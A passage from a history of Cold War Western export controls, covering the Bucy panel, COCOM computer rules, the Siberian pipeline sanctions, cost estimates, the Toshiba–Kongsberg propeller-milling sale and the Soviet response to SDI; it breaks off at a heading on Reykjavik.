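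The panel made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, meaning machines that complete a production line. For example, a factory may have ordinary machines for nine of the ten steps in making a chip and lack only an automatic tester for the tenth. Selling the factory that tester makes its other machines far more useful.

The panel also distinguished gradual improvements from conceptual leaps. Where both countries were improving the same technology step by step, it expected the gap to narrow as knowledge spread, so officials could approve a sale once the buyer would gain little from it. Where the Americans had made a leap, it advised officials to refuse to release anything that had made the leap possible. This advice was hard to apply because officials had to estimate what Soviet engineers would achieve without the sale.

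The Japanese memory factory in Yerevan produced very little despite having full documentation, which shows a weakness in the panel's ranking. The panel had said that teaching works only where local industry can supply the necessary parts and materials. It believed Soviet industry could do so in the fields it studied, but in Yerevan the quality of the metals was too poor.

The advice also suited the manufacturers on the panel, who wanted to sell more products and already guarded their know-how from competitors. However, in 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* still considered the panel's criteria sound in theory, though it found that they had not always been useful in practice.

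### A list that kept growing

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Pentagon to draw up what became the Militarily Critical Technologies List. The Bucy panel had wanted the government to guard know-how closely and free most products from control. The government added controls on know-how but kept many of its existing controls on products.

The list grew partly because nearly every advanced technology has some military use. The Pentagon wrote the list but the Department of Commerce processed most of the licences, so the Pentagon had little reason to keep it short. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed expanding the list, taking stronger action against industrial espionage, and trying to limit Soviet access to university research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A news article, *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*, described the list as covering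 "virtually every high technology known".

Congress wanted the Pentagon's list merged into the control list that exporters used. The National Academies thought this was impossible, because the Pentagon catalogued everything of military value without ranking it, while exporters needed to know exactly which items required a licence. Licensing officers also had to consider whether other countries already sold an item and whether COCOM would agree to restrict it.

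### From Carter's freeze to Operation Exodus

In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and suspended licences for high-technology exports, including some that the Commerce Department had already issued. In March his administration adopted stricter licensing rules and announced that it would veto COCOM exceptions for the Soviet Union. The allies largely accepted this policy but resisted American proposals to restrict big industrial projects.

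The policy could not stop other countries from selling what American firms no longer could. The American company Armco and its partner Nippon Steel lost a contract for a Soviet steel plant after Washington withheld approval, and the French firm Creusot-Loire took the business later that year. Enforcement was also weak: the Commerce Department assigned one official to police the grain embargo, according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985). Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 but kept the restrictions on technology.

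Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, led Reagan's effort to tighten export controls further. Grier (1985) reported in *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* that Perle was the most prominent of the officials who had warned for years that technology transfer threatened American security. The Pentagon already reviewed exports to the Soviet bloc, and Reagan extended its review to selected exports to 15 Western countries through which smugglers might send goods. Government auditors questioned whether this extra review improved decisions.

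The Customs Service began Operation Exodus in late 1981, seizing or holding shipments that lacked a proper licence. Applications for individual licences rose 72 percent, from 71,369 in the 1981 financial year to 122,606 in 1985, outpacing growth in high-technology exports. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* attributes part of this rise to publicity around Exodus, because many small exporters had not known they needed licences. Nobody knew whether the campaign had reduced deliberate smuggling.

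Customs and Commerce also competed with each other. Commerce expanded its own enforcement staff, although they had no police powers. In 1983 its inspector general saw no reason for both agencies to enforce the controls. The Heritage Foundation wanted Customs to take over. It also criticized Commerce for going several years without auditing companies that held distribution licences, which covered many shipments at once. The last audit before that gap had found more than 100 violations by a single company.

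### Computers from mainframes to desktops

COCOM's revised computer rules of July 1984 raised the speed ceiling, freed the simplest home computers from controls, and extended controls on software. The Heritage Foundation saw the rules as evidence that the allies would follow determined American leadership.

A month later IBM announced the PC AT, a desktop computer for offices. In its original version, the AT's Intel 80286 processor took about 1.17 microseconds to add a number from memory and 4 to multiply by one. With the same instruction and number lengths as the System/370 Model 145, COCOM's formula gives:

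40.8 ÷ (0.85 × 1.17 + 0.15 × 4) ≈ 26 million bits per second

This leaves out delays in the AT's memory, so the real figure was somewhat lower. Even so, this desktop computer rated about three times as high as IBM's mid-range mainframe of 1971.

Officials could keep track of mainframes because manufacturers sold few of them and sent engineers to install and service them. Personal computers were harder to track because shops sold hundreds of thousands of them and a buyer could take one home in a car. If dealers sold a million computers, a smuggler who wanted 1,000 needed to divert only one in a thousand. A US Customs officer stationed abroad told the National Academies, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs". Manufacturers outside COCOM were also learning to make compatible machines.

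The National Academies considered it impractical to control what they called "technological commodities." But according to Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a study for the Economic Policy Institute, the government eased licensing for 286-level computers only in 1989, over the Pentagon's strong objections. In 1990 it agreed to lift controls on the faster 386 machines, with some exceptions.

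The Pentagon had some reason to object to selling personal computers to the Soviet Union. Soviet factories made far too few microprocessors, so large imports would have helped Soviet offices and design bureaus. But the Bucy panel's reasoning favored the sales, since using a desktop computer teaches a customer little about making chips.

### The pipeline dispute

The hardest test of American re-export rules concerned a pipeline that the Soviet Union was preparing to build in 1981 to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. European firms had signed contracts to supply equipment for it. Pumping the gas required large turbines. Companies in Britain, West Germany and Italy planned to build them with rotors from General Electric, and the French company Alsthom could make the rotors under an American licence.

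After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The wider ban was meant to stop Alsthom from replacing General Electric as the source of rotors. It also applied to contracts that the Europeans had signed before the sanctions began.

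The European governments refused to accept the ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain told firms in Britain to ignore the American order. The European Community protested that the ban violated international law, and European leaders pointed out that Reagan was still allowing American grain sales to the Soviet Union. The United States then cut off several of the companies from American oil and gas equipment, but they kept shipping.

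Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. His administration said the allies had agreed to study tighter limits on trade with the East, although President Mitterrand denied that France had joined any such deal. Siberian gas began to reach France at the start of 1984, roughly on schedule.

The sanctions prompted Moscow to launch a crash program to build its own large turbines. This supports the claim that refusals encouraged Soviet substitutes, although these turbines were for moving gas.

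The United States could have kept punishing the European firms, but this would have increasingly strained its alliances. Lind and Mastanduno cite this kind of extraterritorial control as a cause of political crises among the allies. The pipeline ban was especially hard to defend because it punished Moscow for its conduct in Poland and had little to do with keeping military technology from the Soviets. The National Academies later found much less agreement among the allies on political sanctions than on security controls, and urged Washington to keep the two separate.

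Independent foreign companies often ignored the re-export rules in ordinary trade as well. About 90 percent of re-export applications by value came from American companies and their foreign affiliates, though trade within such companies made up only 30 to 40 percent of American exports. In a sample from three major COCOM countries, affiliates of American companies submitted 87 to 98 percent of the applications. Independent foreign companies either did not know about the rules or did not take them seriously.

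### What the controls cost American firms

In January 1987 the National Academies published their study of the whole export control system. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the panel, whose members included former defense secretary Melvin Laird and former CIA deputy director Bobby Inman. Perle suggested that the panel cared more about business profits than national security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Several members worked for technology companies, but Perle's explanation is too simple because the panel also included former military and intelligence leaders.

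Finan estimated for the panel that the controls cost $9.3 billion in 1985 (*Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*).

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of refused licences | 0.5 |
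| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

The largest figure is extrapolated from a single industry. The United States had loosened and then tightened its rules for analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify substances, so Finan could compare exports under the looser and tighter rules. He estimated that controls had reduced instrument exports by 7 to 12 percent. He chose 10 percent and applied it to all exports to COCOM countries other than Canada under individual licences. For other Western countries he adjusted the rate based on interviews. He then assumed half the rate for goods under bulk licences and a tenth for goods that needed no prior approval. If he had used 7 percent for instruments, the estimate of lost Western sales would fall to $4.1 billion, and at 12 percent it would rise to $7.1 billion.

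Finan considered his estimate conservative because it left out small firms that never tried to export and long-term damage to customer relations. But the total counts some money twice, since research spending and profits both come out of sales. He estimated 188,000 lost jobs by multiplying the $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion, though some of those workers might have found other jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* warns that lost sales alone are probably an inaccurate measure of the economic burden.

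The panel's other evidence suggests that the burden was real. In its survey of 170 companies, 52 percent reported losing sales mainly because of export controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a non-US supplier. Because these companies had an interest in looser rules, the licensing records are more neutral evidence. Ninety percent of individual applications were for exports to non-communist countries, and about two thirds were for goods that COCOM members could sell to China without asking the committee. Only about 13 percent were for very sensitive items.

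The panel recommended that the United States generally control only what COCOM controlled and stop requiring re-export approval in countries with equivalent rules. It wanted less sensitive items to drop off COCOM's list after four years unless members justified keeping them, and it wanted the Pentagon to reduce its detailed review of licences. The panel still considered controls justified and thought that losses of technology would have been considerably worse without the Pentagon's efforts. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* overstated the panel's view when it reported that, according to the study, the controls had not significantly improved American security.

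### Refused licences and denied capability

The Pentagon had published its own calculation in 1985. Military and technical experts selected 79 important cases from about 2,000 applications, mostly ones that the government had refused in 1983 and 1984. They estimated that approving the 79 would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years and forced the United States and its allies to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in response. Senator William Armstrong made the same argument more bluntly, complaining that Americans were "financing two military budgets", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

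The allied savings come to $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year, far less than Finan's estimate of a $9.3 billion annual cost. But that comparison is unfair to the Pentagon, because its cases came from about two years of applications. If each year's refusals were worth half the total, they would eventually save $3.7 billion to $7.3 billion, which is much closer to the annual cost.

However, the Pentagon's 79 cases involved advanced technology going directly to the Soviet bloc, while most of the losses Finan estimated came from lost sales to Western customers, mainly of less sensitive goods. Washington could therefore have avoided much of this cost without approving any of the 79 cases.

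The Heritage Foundation objected to relaxing controls on Western trade, arguing that smugglers now sent most diverted goods through Western countries, as they had tried to do with the VAX computers. To address this problem, the National Academies proposed that those countries enforce common controls themselves. That depended on reliable allies, and a few months later the Toshiba scandal gave Washington reason to doubt them.

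More seriously, the Pentagon's estimate treated every refused licence as a capability the Soviet Union never obtained. A National Academies panel pointed out that the estimate's experts did not check whether Soviet buyers could get the technology elsewhere or whether Soviet industry could use it. The panel asked for the supporting data but never received them. It also found no support in the study's text for a widely quoted claim that Soviet acquisitions cost the West $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

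Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the US government refuses 100 licences. If buyers can find an equivalent elsewhere in 50 cases and smuggle the item in another 15, the refusals keep out 35 items. If Soviet factories could have made good use of only 20 of those, the controls denied the Soviet Union 20 useful capabilities, not the 100 that the Pentagon would have counted. Some of those 20 were denied only until Soviet engineers developed their own.

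The best evidence that controls hindered the Soviet Union comes from higher prices and delays. Intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they obtained illegally. The Farewell papers show that many Soviet requests also went unmet each year, but not how many went unmet because of export controls. The National Academies concluded that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it completely. Nobody knew how much the controls had delayed advanced Soviet weapons.

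The dates of Soviet chips also leave it unclear whether the tighter embargo worked. Soviet processors lagged further behind in the early 1980s, which is consistent with the embargo starting to work, but engineers must have started on many of them before 1980, and larger chips were harder to copy anyway. Tighter controls are more likely to have hurt Soviet programs that needed a continuing supply of advanced production machines. The National Academies thought most of the benefits came from controlling a narrow range of goods, including very fast computers, extremely precise test instruments and equipment for making dense chips.

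## The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale of milling machines

In 1983 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped the Soviet Union eight large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied computers to guide the most advanced of them. The sale broke COCOM's rules, and both companies deceived their governments to get it approved. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear.

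### An order for a Leningrad shipyard

In late 1979, the Soviet trade organization Tekmashimport asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes Tekmashimport as linked to the KGB. Wako's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, brought in Toshiba Machine, which agreed to sell four machines for $17 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tons and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across, according to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a Norwegian study of the affair.

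A milling machine removes metal with a rotating cutter, and an axis is one direction in which it can move or turn the cutter or the workpiece. Two axes are enough to trace a flat outline, while five can in principle bring the cutter to any point on a curved blade at any angle. The Toshiba machines could move on nine axes at once. COCOM let its members sell two-axis controllers, and governments could approve three-axis controllers in particular cases.

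The Soviet buyers insisted on Kongsberg's controllers. Kongsberg had recently won a large order from Atommash, a Soviet maker of nuclear power equipment, but its data division had hardly ever made a profit. COCOM's rules hurt Kongsberg more than most firms, because it specialized in controlling complicated machines and could legally sell the Soviet bloc only simple systems, which bigger competitors also made. It signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981. Its sales manager, Bernard Green, later said Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had followed the rules.

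Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s. A French rival, Ratier-Forest, then apparently took the business, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

Wako's trade with Vietnam had drawn the attention of Japanese export officials, so the large trading house C. Itoh handled the shipment. Toshiba Machine told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry that it was sending a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, to an electric utility in Leningrad. That model did not appear in the company's sales brochures (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*), but none of the ministry's inspectors questioned the application. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that it was exporting the two-axis version of its NC 2000 controller but supplied a nine-axis one.

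Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked the paperwork but did not inspect the crates. Japan's licensing system relied on companies to tell the truth, and the National Academies found that the system had worked without major controversy for over thirty years. So the sellers did not need front companies like the ones Richard Mueller had used for his VAX computers. The machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over eighteen months to install them.

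Kumagai later lost his job. Japanese officials said he demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the case together from separate clues. When the Japanese government inquired, Toshiba Machine employees filed more false reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo with details in December 1986, and the US government told Norway the next month.

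In March 1987 Richard Perle, arguing in Congress against looser export controls, said that two companies he did not name had badly damaged American security. Newspapers named them that spring. According to The Christian Science Monitor, lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly approved the sale.

### Why propellers make noise

A propeller blade drives a vessel forward by raising the water pressure behind it and lowering the pressure in front. If the pressure in front falls far enough, the water boils without being heated and forms bubbles, which collapse noisily. This is called cavitation, and it begins when:

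K × ½ρV² = P

V is the blade's speed through the water and ρ is the water's density. P is the surrounding pressure minus the small pressure at which water boils, and K depends on the blade's shape at the point where bubbles form first. At a depth of 50 metres, P is about 600,000 pascals. If K is 1, bubbles form at about 34 metres per second, which the tip of a five-metre propeller reaches at 131 turns a minute (ignoring the submarine's forward motion). A ridge or badly curved edge that doubles K lowers the limit to 24 metres per second, or 93 turns a minute. A submarine with the rougher propeller has to travel more slowly or dive deeper to stay quiet.

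Propellers also produce steady tones. The fins and rudders in front of the propeller disturb the water, which jolts each blade as it passes through. Seven blades turning twice a second make a tone of 14 hertz, and such low sounds travel a long way. Ira Dyer, a professor of ocean engineering whom Wrubel cites, said that one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia. Designers can weaken the tones by sweeping the blades back in a curve, so that each one enters the disturbed water gradually.

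American forces tracked Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them, which works only if a submarine's sound stands out from the noise of the sea. If the sound spreads equally in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a submarine that emits a twentieth as much sound can be heard at 1/√20, or 22 percent, of the previous distance. If a layer of water traps the sound so that it spreads only sideways, the range falls to 5 percent of the previous distance. Sound in the ocean often spreads in a way that is somewhere between these two cases.

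### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

Lind and Mastanduno open their study by claiming that the milling machines made Soviet submarines quieter. They write that American analysts found unusually advanced Soviet propellers in 1987, that these propellers made the submarines much stealthier, and that an investigation then uncovered the sale. But Kumagai had written to COCOM about the sale more than a year earlier, and the submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s.

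Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment said that many small changes had halved the noise of Soviet submarines every three years. At that rate, a decline that began in 1968 would have cut the noise to a twentieth by 1981, two years before the first machines were delivered. Some American politicians credited the machines alone with a reduction of that size.

The dates of the new submarine classes also suggest that the machines had a limited effect. The Oscar, Kilo and Typhoon classes appeared between 1981 and 1983, too early for the Toshiba machines to have contributed much. The Sierra, Mike and Akula followed in 1984 and 1985, so Soviet engineers must have designed them before the machines arrived. However, a shipyard can fit a new propeller late in construction or during a refit. Americans reported following a noisy Soviet submarine into port and finding it much quieter when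 it came out. The yard could have changed the propeller or worked on the submarine's machinery.

Wicken judged that machinery was probably the larger source of noise on a nuclear submarine, because pumps and turbines shake the hull. Builders reduce this by standing the machinery on flexible mounts. In a simple model, a machine that vibrates 50 times a second, on mounts that naturally bounce 5 times a second, passes only about 1 percent of the shaking force to the hull. In a real submarine more vibration reaches the hull, because pipes and shafts carry some of it past the mounts. Milling a better propeller does not reduce this noise. If machinery produces 80 percent of a submarine's sound and the propeller 20 percent, even a silent propeller shortens the detection range by only 11 percent when the sound spreads in all directions. The propeller matters more at high speed, when it is more likely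 to cavitate.

Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame on John Walker, an American naval warrant officer who sold secrets to Moscow for 17 years before his arrest. In Wrubel's account, Walker's ring warned the Soviet Union that its propellers made its submarines easy to detect, and Moscow then sought machines to make better propellers. If so, Walker's spying led Moscow to seek the equipment that Toshiba partly supplied. Walker's ring also revealed where the Americans had placed their listening equipment, which could have helped Soviet captains avoid detection even if their submarines were no quieter.

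The strongest evidence against the claim is that the Baltic Shipyard already had similar machines. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg sold 32 controllers for Soviet use, many of them on Ratier-Forest machines that cut ship propellers, turbine blades and propeller models. Some went to the Baltic Shipyard and others to a yard in Kiev. These machines moved on five axes, so they could in principle cut the same shapes as Toshiba's, though not necessarily at the same size or with the same accuracy. In COCOM, France rejected the British and American view that the embargo covered the sale. Toshiba stood to benefit from pointing to the French machines, but a Norwegian police investigation confirmed that Kongsberg had supplied their controllers.

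The police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union and found that 112 of the sales broke COCOM's rules. Firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had supplied machines to go with the controllers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The newspaper's *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that the police also found signs that American companies had broken the rules. Wicken considers most of the violations minor, because governments routinely approved three-axis controllers when companies asked. He counts 17 controllers that gave Soviet industry more than COCOM would have accepted, including ten for French five-axis machines in the early 1980s.

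Toshiba's machines probably let the Soviet navy make good propellers faster. Soviet scientists had published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974, and Norwegian and American specialists apparently agreed that Soviet workers could finish such propellers by hand. American yards still did part of this work by hand. But hand finishing was slow, and Erik Klippenberg, who directed the Norwegian research establishment, thought the main Soviet gain was in production capacity. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, said in 1986 that the Soviet Union had mostly made its own advances in submarines, but he named production technology as one of two exceptions.

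It is uncertain which machines made the submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines in 1984, and American officials came to believe that these made the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis machines made propellers for aircraft carriers.

### Estimates of the damage

A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it. The estimate given at a Senate hearing in June 1987 was $20 billion to $30 billion. According to a Washington Post report that Wrubel cites, modifying American detection equipment to pick up the quieter submarines could cost more than $10 billion.

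Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO had once heard Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and now heard them only from 10. For this to be true, the submarines would have to emit 1/20 as much sound as before if the sound spread only sideways, or 1/400 as much if it spread in all directions. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare on the Navy's staff, was much less alarmed and called the recent Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Jarl Johnsen, a Norwegian defence researcher who advised his government on the case, also thought the Americans had overstated the damage, though Norway had reason to play it down.

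The highest estimate is nearly 1,800 times the price of the machines. It is believable only if the sale caused most of the quieting and the Navy would not have spent the money otherwise. But the Navy spent or budgeted $15 billion between 1983 and 1987 on research into new ways to detect submarines, starting before Washington knew about the sale. If the machines did add to American military spending, the breach of the embargo, rather than the embargo itself, intensified the arms race.

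### Punishing the companies

In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although investigators had found no evidence that they knew of the deal.

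Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. In Norway, breaking COCOM's rules was not itself a crime, so prosecutors charged Green with giving officials false information. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company, proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, and planned to increase its licensing staff of only six by about half. According to a State Department paper in the files of the CIA (1987), both governments had recognized that their old penalties were too weak.

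Congress wanted to punish the companies itself. Members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and one measure against the companies passed by 415 votes to 1. The Senate approved an amendment by Jake Garn that would have barred both corporate groups from the American market for two to five years. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington in July 1987 and described the atmosphere as "extremely severe".

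Wicken attributes much of the anger to the American trade deficit with Japan and a feeling that allies were taking advantage of the United States. Pentagon officials who were fighting to keep strict export controls also gained from publicizing the case.

The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions. In September 1987, the White House argued that the problem went beyond two firms (Reagan Library, 1987). American companies such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Honeywell lobbied against an import ban because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, had no other source for one of its printers. The trade act that Congress passed in 1988 was milder than Garn's proposal. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and it barred them and their parent companies from US government contracts, with some exceptions.

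The allies had defied Washington over the Siberian pipeline, but they agreed that this sale was wrong and disagreed only about who should punish it. Wrubel argued that the United States should leave punishment to Japan and Norway unless their penalties proved inadequate, since the sale involved no American goods. In January 1988 COCOM's members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and shorten the control list. They hoped this would persuade Congress to drop the sanctions, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

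### A few machines or thousands of products

In a little over two years from 1982, American authorities uncovered 2,851 attempts to export technology illegally, worth $177 million in total, or about $62,000 each on average. Toshiba's order for the four nine-axis machines was worth a tenth of that total, but it probably helped the Soviet military more than most of those shipments could have, because the machines could keep making propellers after a single sale. If each machine finished ten propellers a year, the four could supply 300 submarines with one propeller each in seven and a half years.

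The sale supports the Bucy panel's advice to concentrate export controls on machines that complete a production line. Soviet engineers already knew how a quiet propeller should be shaped and could make one slowly, so machines that cut faster were immediately useful to them. The Yerevan memory factory, by contrast, had lacked suitable metals.

Buyers of production machines also depend on the seller for longer than buyers of most finished products do. Toshiba Machine's contract included five years of service and spare parts, and engineers had to travel to Leningrad to get the machines working. An alert government would have had several chances to notice the deal after the first shipment, and could have cut off parts and software even if it was too late to recover the machines.

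A short list of controlled machines is of little use if nobody checks that the machine being shipped is the one on the licence. The Toshiba machines weighed 100 tons or more each and still got through on false papers. All the suppliers also have to refuse to sell. When Toshiba Machine obeyed the rules in the 1970s, it apparently lost the order to a French company, and the Soviet Union got its machines anyway.

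## Missile defense, technology denial and the end of the Cold War

While American officials were trying to keep computers and machine tools out of Soviet hands, Reagan opened a new field of military competition. On 23 March 1983 he called for defenses that could destroy long-range missiles before they reached American soil. The next year his administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, to study lasers, interceptors and sensors, many of them for use in space.

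Some writers credit SDI and the embargo together with winning the Cold War. In their view, SDI moved the arms race into fields where Soviet industry was weakest, while COCOM kept that industry from catching up. Moscow could not afford the race, they argue, and gave in. Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) is a well-known version of this argument.

The Soviet Union could have given in to this pressure in several ways. The pressure may have led Mikhail Gorbachev to reform the Soviet system after he took power in March 1985, in which case Soviet leaders should have been discussing the cost of matching SDI when they chose to reform. It may have made him concede on nuclear weapons, in which case the Soviet reason for giving up missiles should have been to limit SDI or to escape the race. Or it may have brought down the Soviet state in December 1991, in which case SDI or the embargo should have added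 noticeably to the strain on Soviet finances.

### What Reagan's directives intended

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 66, *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (White House, 1982), in November 1982, when he lifted the pipeline sanctions. In return, he wanted the allies to "add critical technologies and equipment to the COCOM list" and control other advanced equipment, including some for oil and gas. He also wanted them to tighten credit and buy no Soviet gas beyond existing contracts. Talks on these American goals had just begun, and the allies had not accepted them.

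Directive 75, the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), followed in January 1983. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia on Reagan's staff, drafted it, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. In it, Reagan called for exploiting American advances in military technology while tightening controls on dual-use goods. He also wanted to avoid "unduly easing the burden of Soviet resource allocation decisions", to keep up pressure for change in the Soviet system.

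The Reagan administration intended to put pressure on the Soviet economy, but it expected modest results. Directive 75 called for promoting change "within the narrow limits available to us" and warned against expecting a rapid breakthrough. It also allowed unsubsidized trade in goods such as grain. Reagan signed it two months before he announced SDI, and it does not mention missile defense. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs from 1983 and became ambassador to Moscow in 1987, has long maintained that the administration wanted to change Soviet behaviour, not destroy the Soviet Union, and the directive mostly supports him.

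### Why SDI alarmed Moscow

Soviet leaders protested loudly against SDI, partly because of cost and partly because a limited missile defense is most useful to a country that strikes first. A defense that can stop 500 warheads would stop about 8 percent of an attack by 6,000. If the defending country had already destroyed nine tenths of those warheads on the ground, the same defense would stop 83 percent of the remaining 600.

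In *The strategic offense initiative*, the historian Peter Westwick (2008) describes a Soviet fear that most accounts overlook, that lasers in orbit could attack targets on the ground. Soviet officials therefore called SDI's devices "space-strike weapons". A 25-megawatt laser could deliver a kilojoule per square centimetre to a target one metre square in 0.4 seconds, and Westwick notes that a similar dose on the ground would be far more than enough to start fires or kill people. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that such weapons could carry out a first strike almost instantly.

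Some Americans also took the danger seriously. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, two analysts at a defense think tank, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn a city in minutes. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department the next year that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. A Soviet leader who feared sudden attack had reason to oppose SDI even if matching it would have cost nothing.

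Soviet scientists doubted that SDI would work. The VPK asked a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess laser and particle-beam weapons, and the commission concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew the difficulties because they had abandoned their own laser program for missile defense in 1978. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?"

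### A matching program, then a cheaper one

The weapons ministries were more enthusiastic than the scientists, because SDI gave them an argument for more money. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, and two countermeasure programs followed in 1987. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* reconstructs all four from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party secretary for the defense industry.

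| Program | Approved | Ministry | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Radio Industry | Ground-based missile defense, including Moscow's A-135 and its planned successors |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | General Machine Building | Space-based defenses, anti-satellite weapons, and most launchers and satellites |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | August 1987 | General Machine Building | Missiles better able to get through a defense |
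| Kontseptsiya-R | mid-1987 | Radio Industry | Weapons for attacking satellites, early warning and space surveillance |

The 1985 programs were meant to give the Soviet Union the technical basis for a layered missile defense by 1995, in case it needed one, but did not commit it to deploying anything. Many of the projects were older than SDI. SK-1000 included the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle, probably because the ministry hoped the link to SDI would protect their funding.

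Soviet estimates in Kataev's papers put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. The comparison exaggerates how much Moscow saved by choosing countermeasures, because SK-1000 included much that Moscow wanted anyway. It also leaves out Protivodeystviye, for which Podvig gives no cost.

The most visible Soviet project was Polyus, also called Skif-DM, an 80-ton spacecraft built to test parts of an orbiting laser weapon. Soviet designers had been working on the laser since 1976 but still had none suitable for space. In 1985 the government ordered them to fly a mock-up quickly. By early 1987 Gorbachev was campaigning against weapons in space, which made the planned experiments a diplomatic embarrassment, and officials cancelled them. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket performed well,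 but Polyus was upside down when it fired its own engines and fell into the South Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

Countermeasures required much less new technology than missile defense did. Engineers proposed missiles that burned their fuel faster, spun in flight, carried heat-absorbing coatings or released decoys. Suppose a laser satellite takes 0.4 seconds to burn through a missile and 0.6 seconds to aim at the next one. It can destroy 300 missiles during a 300-second launch phase. If the missiles spin, the laser heats each part of the skin only some of the time, so burning through takes about π times as long, or 1.3 seconds. If faster-burning engines also halve the launch phase, the satellite can destroy only about 80 missiles, and the defender needs nearly four times as many satellites. Another Soviet proposal was to give a large missile eight second stages,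 which would present the defense with eight targets early in the flight.

Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it added substantially to the burden of military spending. Most of the new projects never got beyond paper studies, and the expensive projects were already under way. He relies mainly on hardware and flight tests because Soviet cost figures are unreliable. His conclusion is convincing for what the Soviet Union built, but Soviet leaders may still have feared what a full competition would cost later.

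SDI also encouraged some new Soviet weapons. In 1987 designers began work on Albatros, a gliding warhead meant to evade defenses, and they flew it twice in 1990. They tested a new satellite interceptor the same year. These programs are evidence that SDI modestly intensified the arms race, but they have little to do with COCOM.

### Reykjavik

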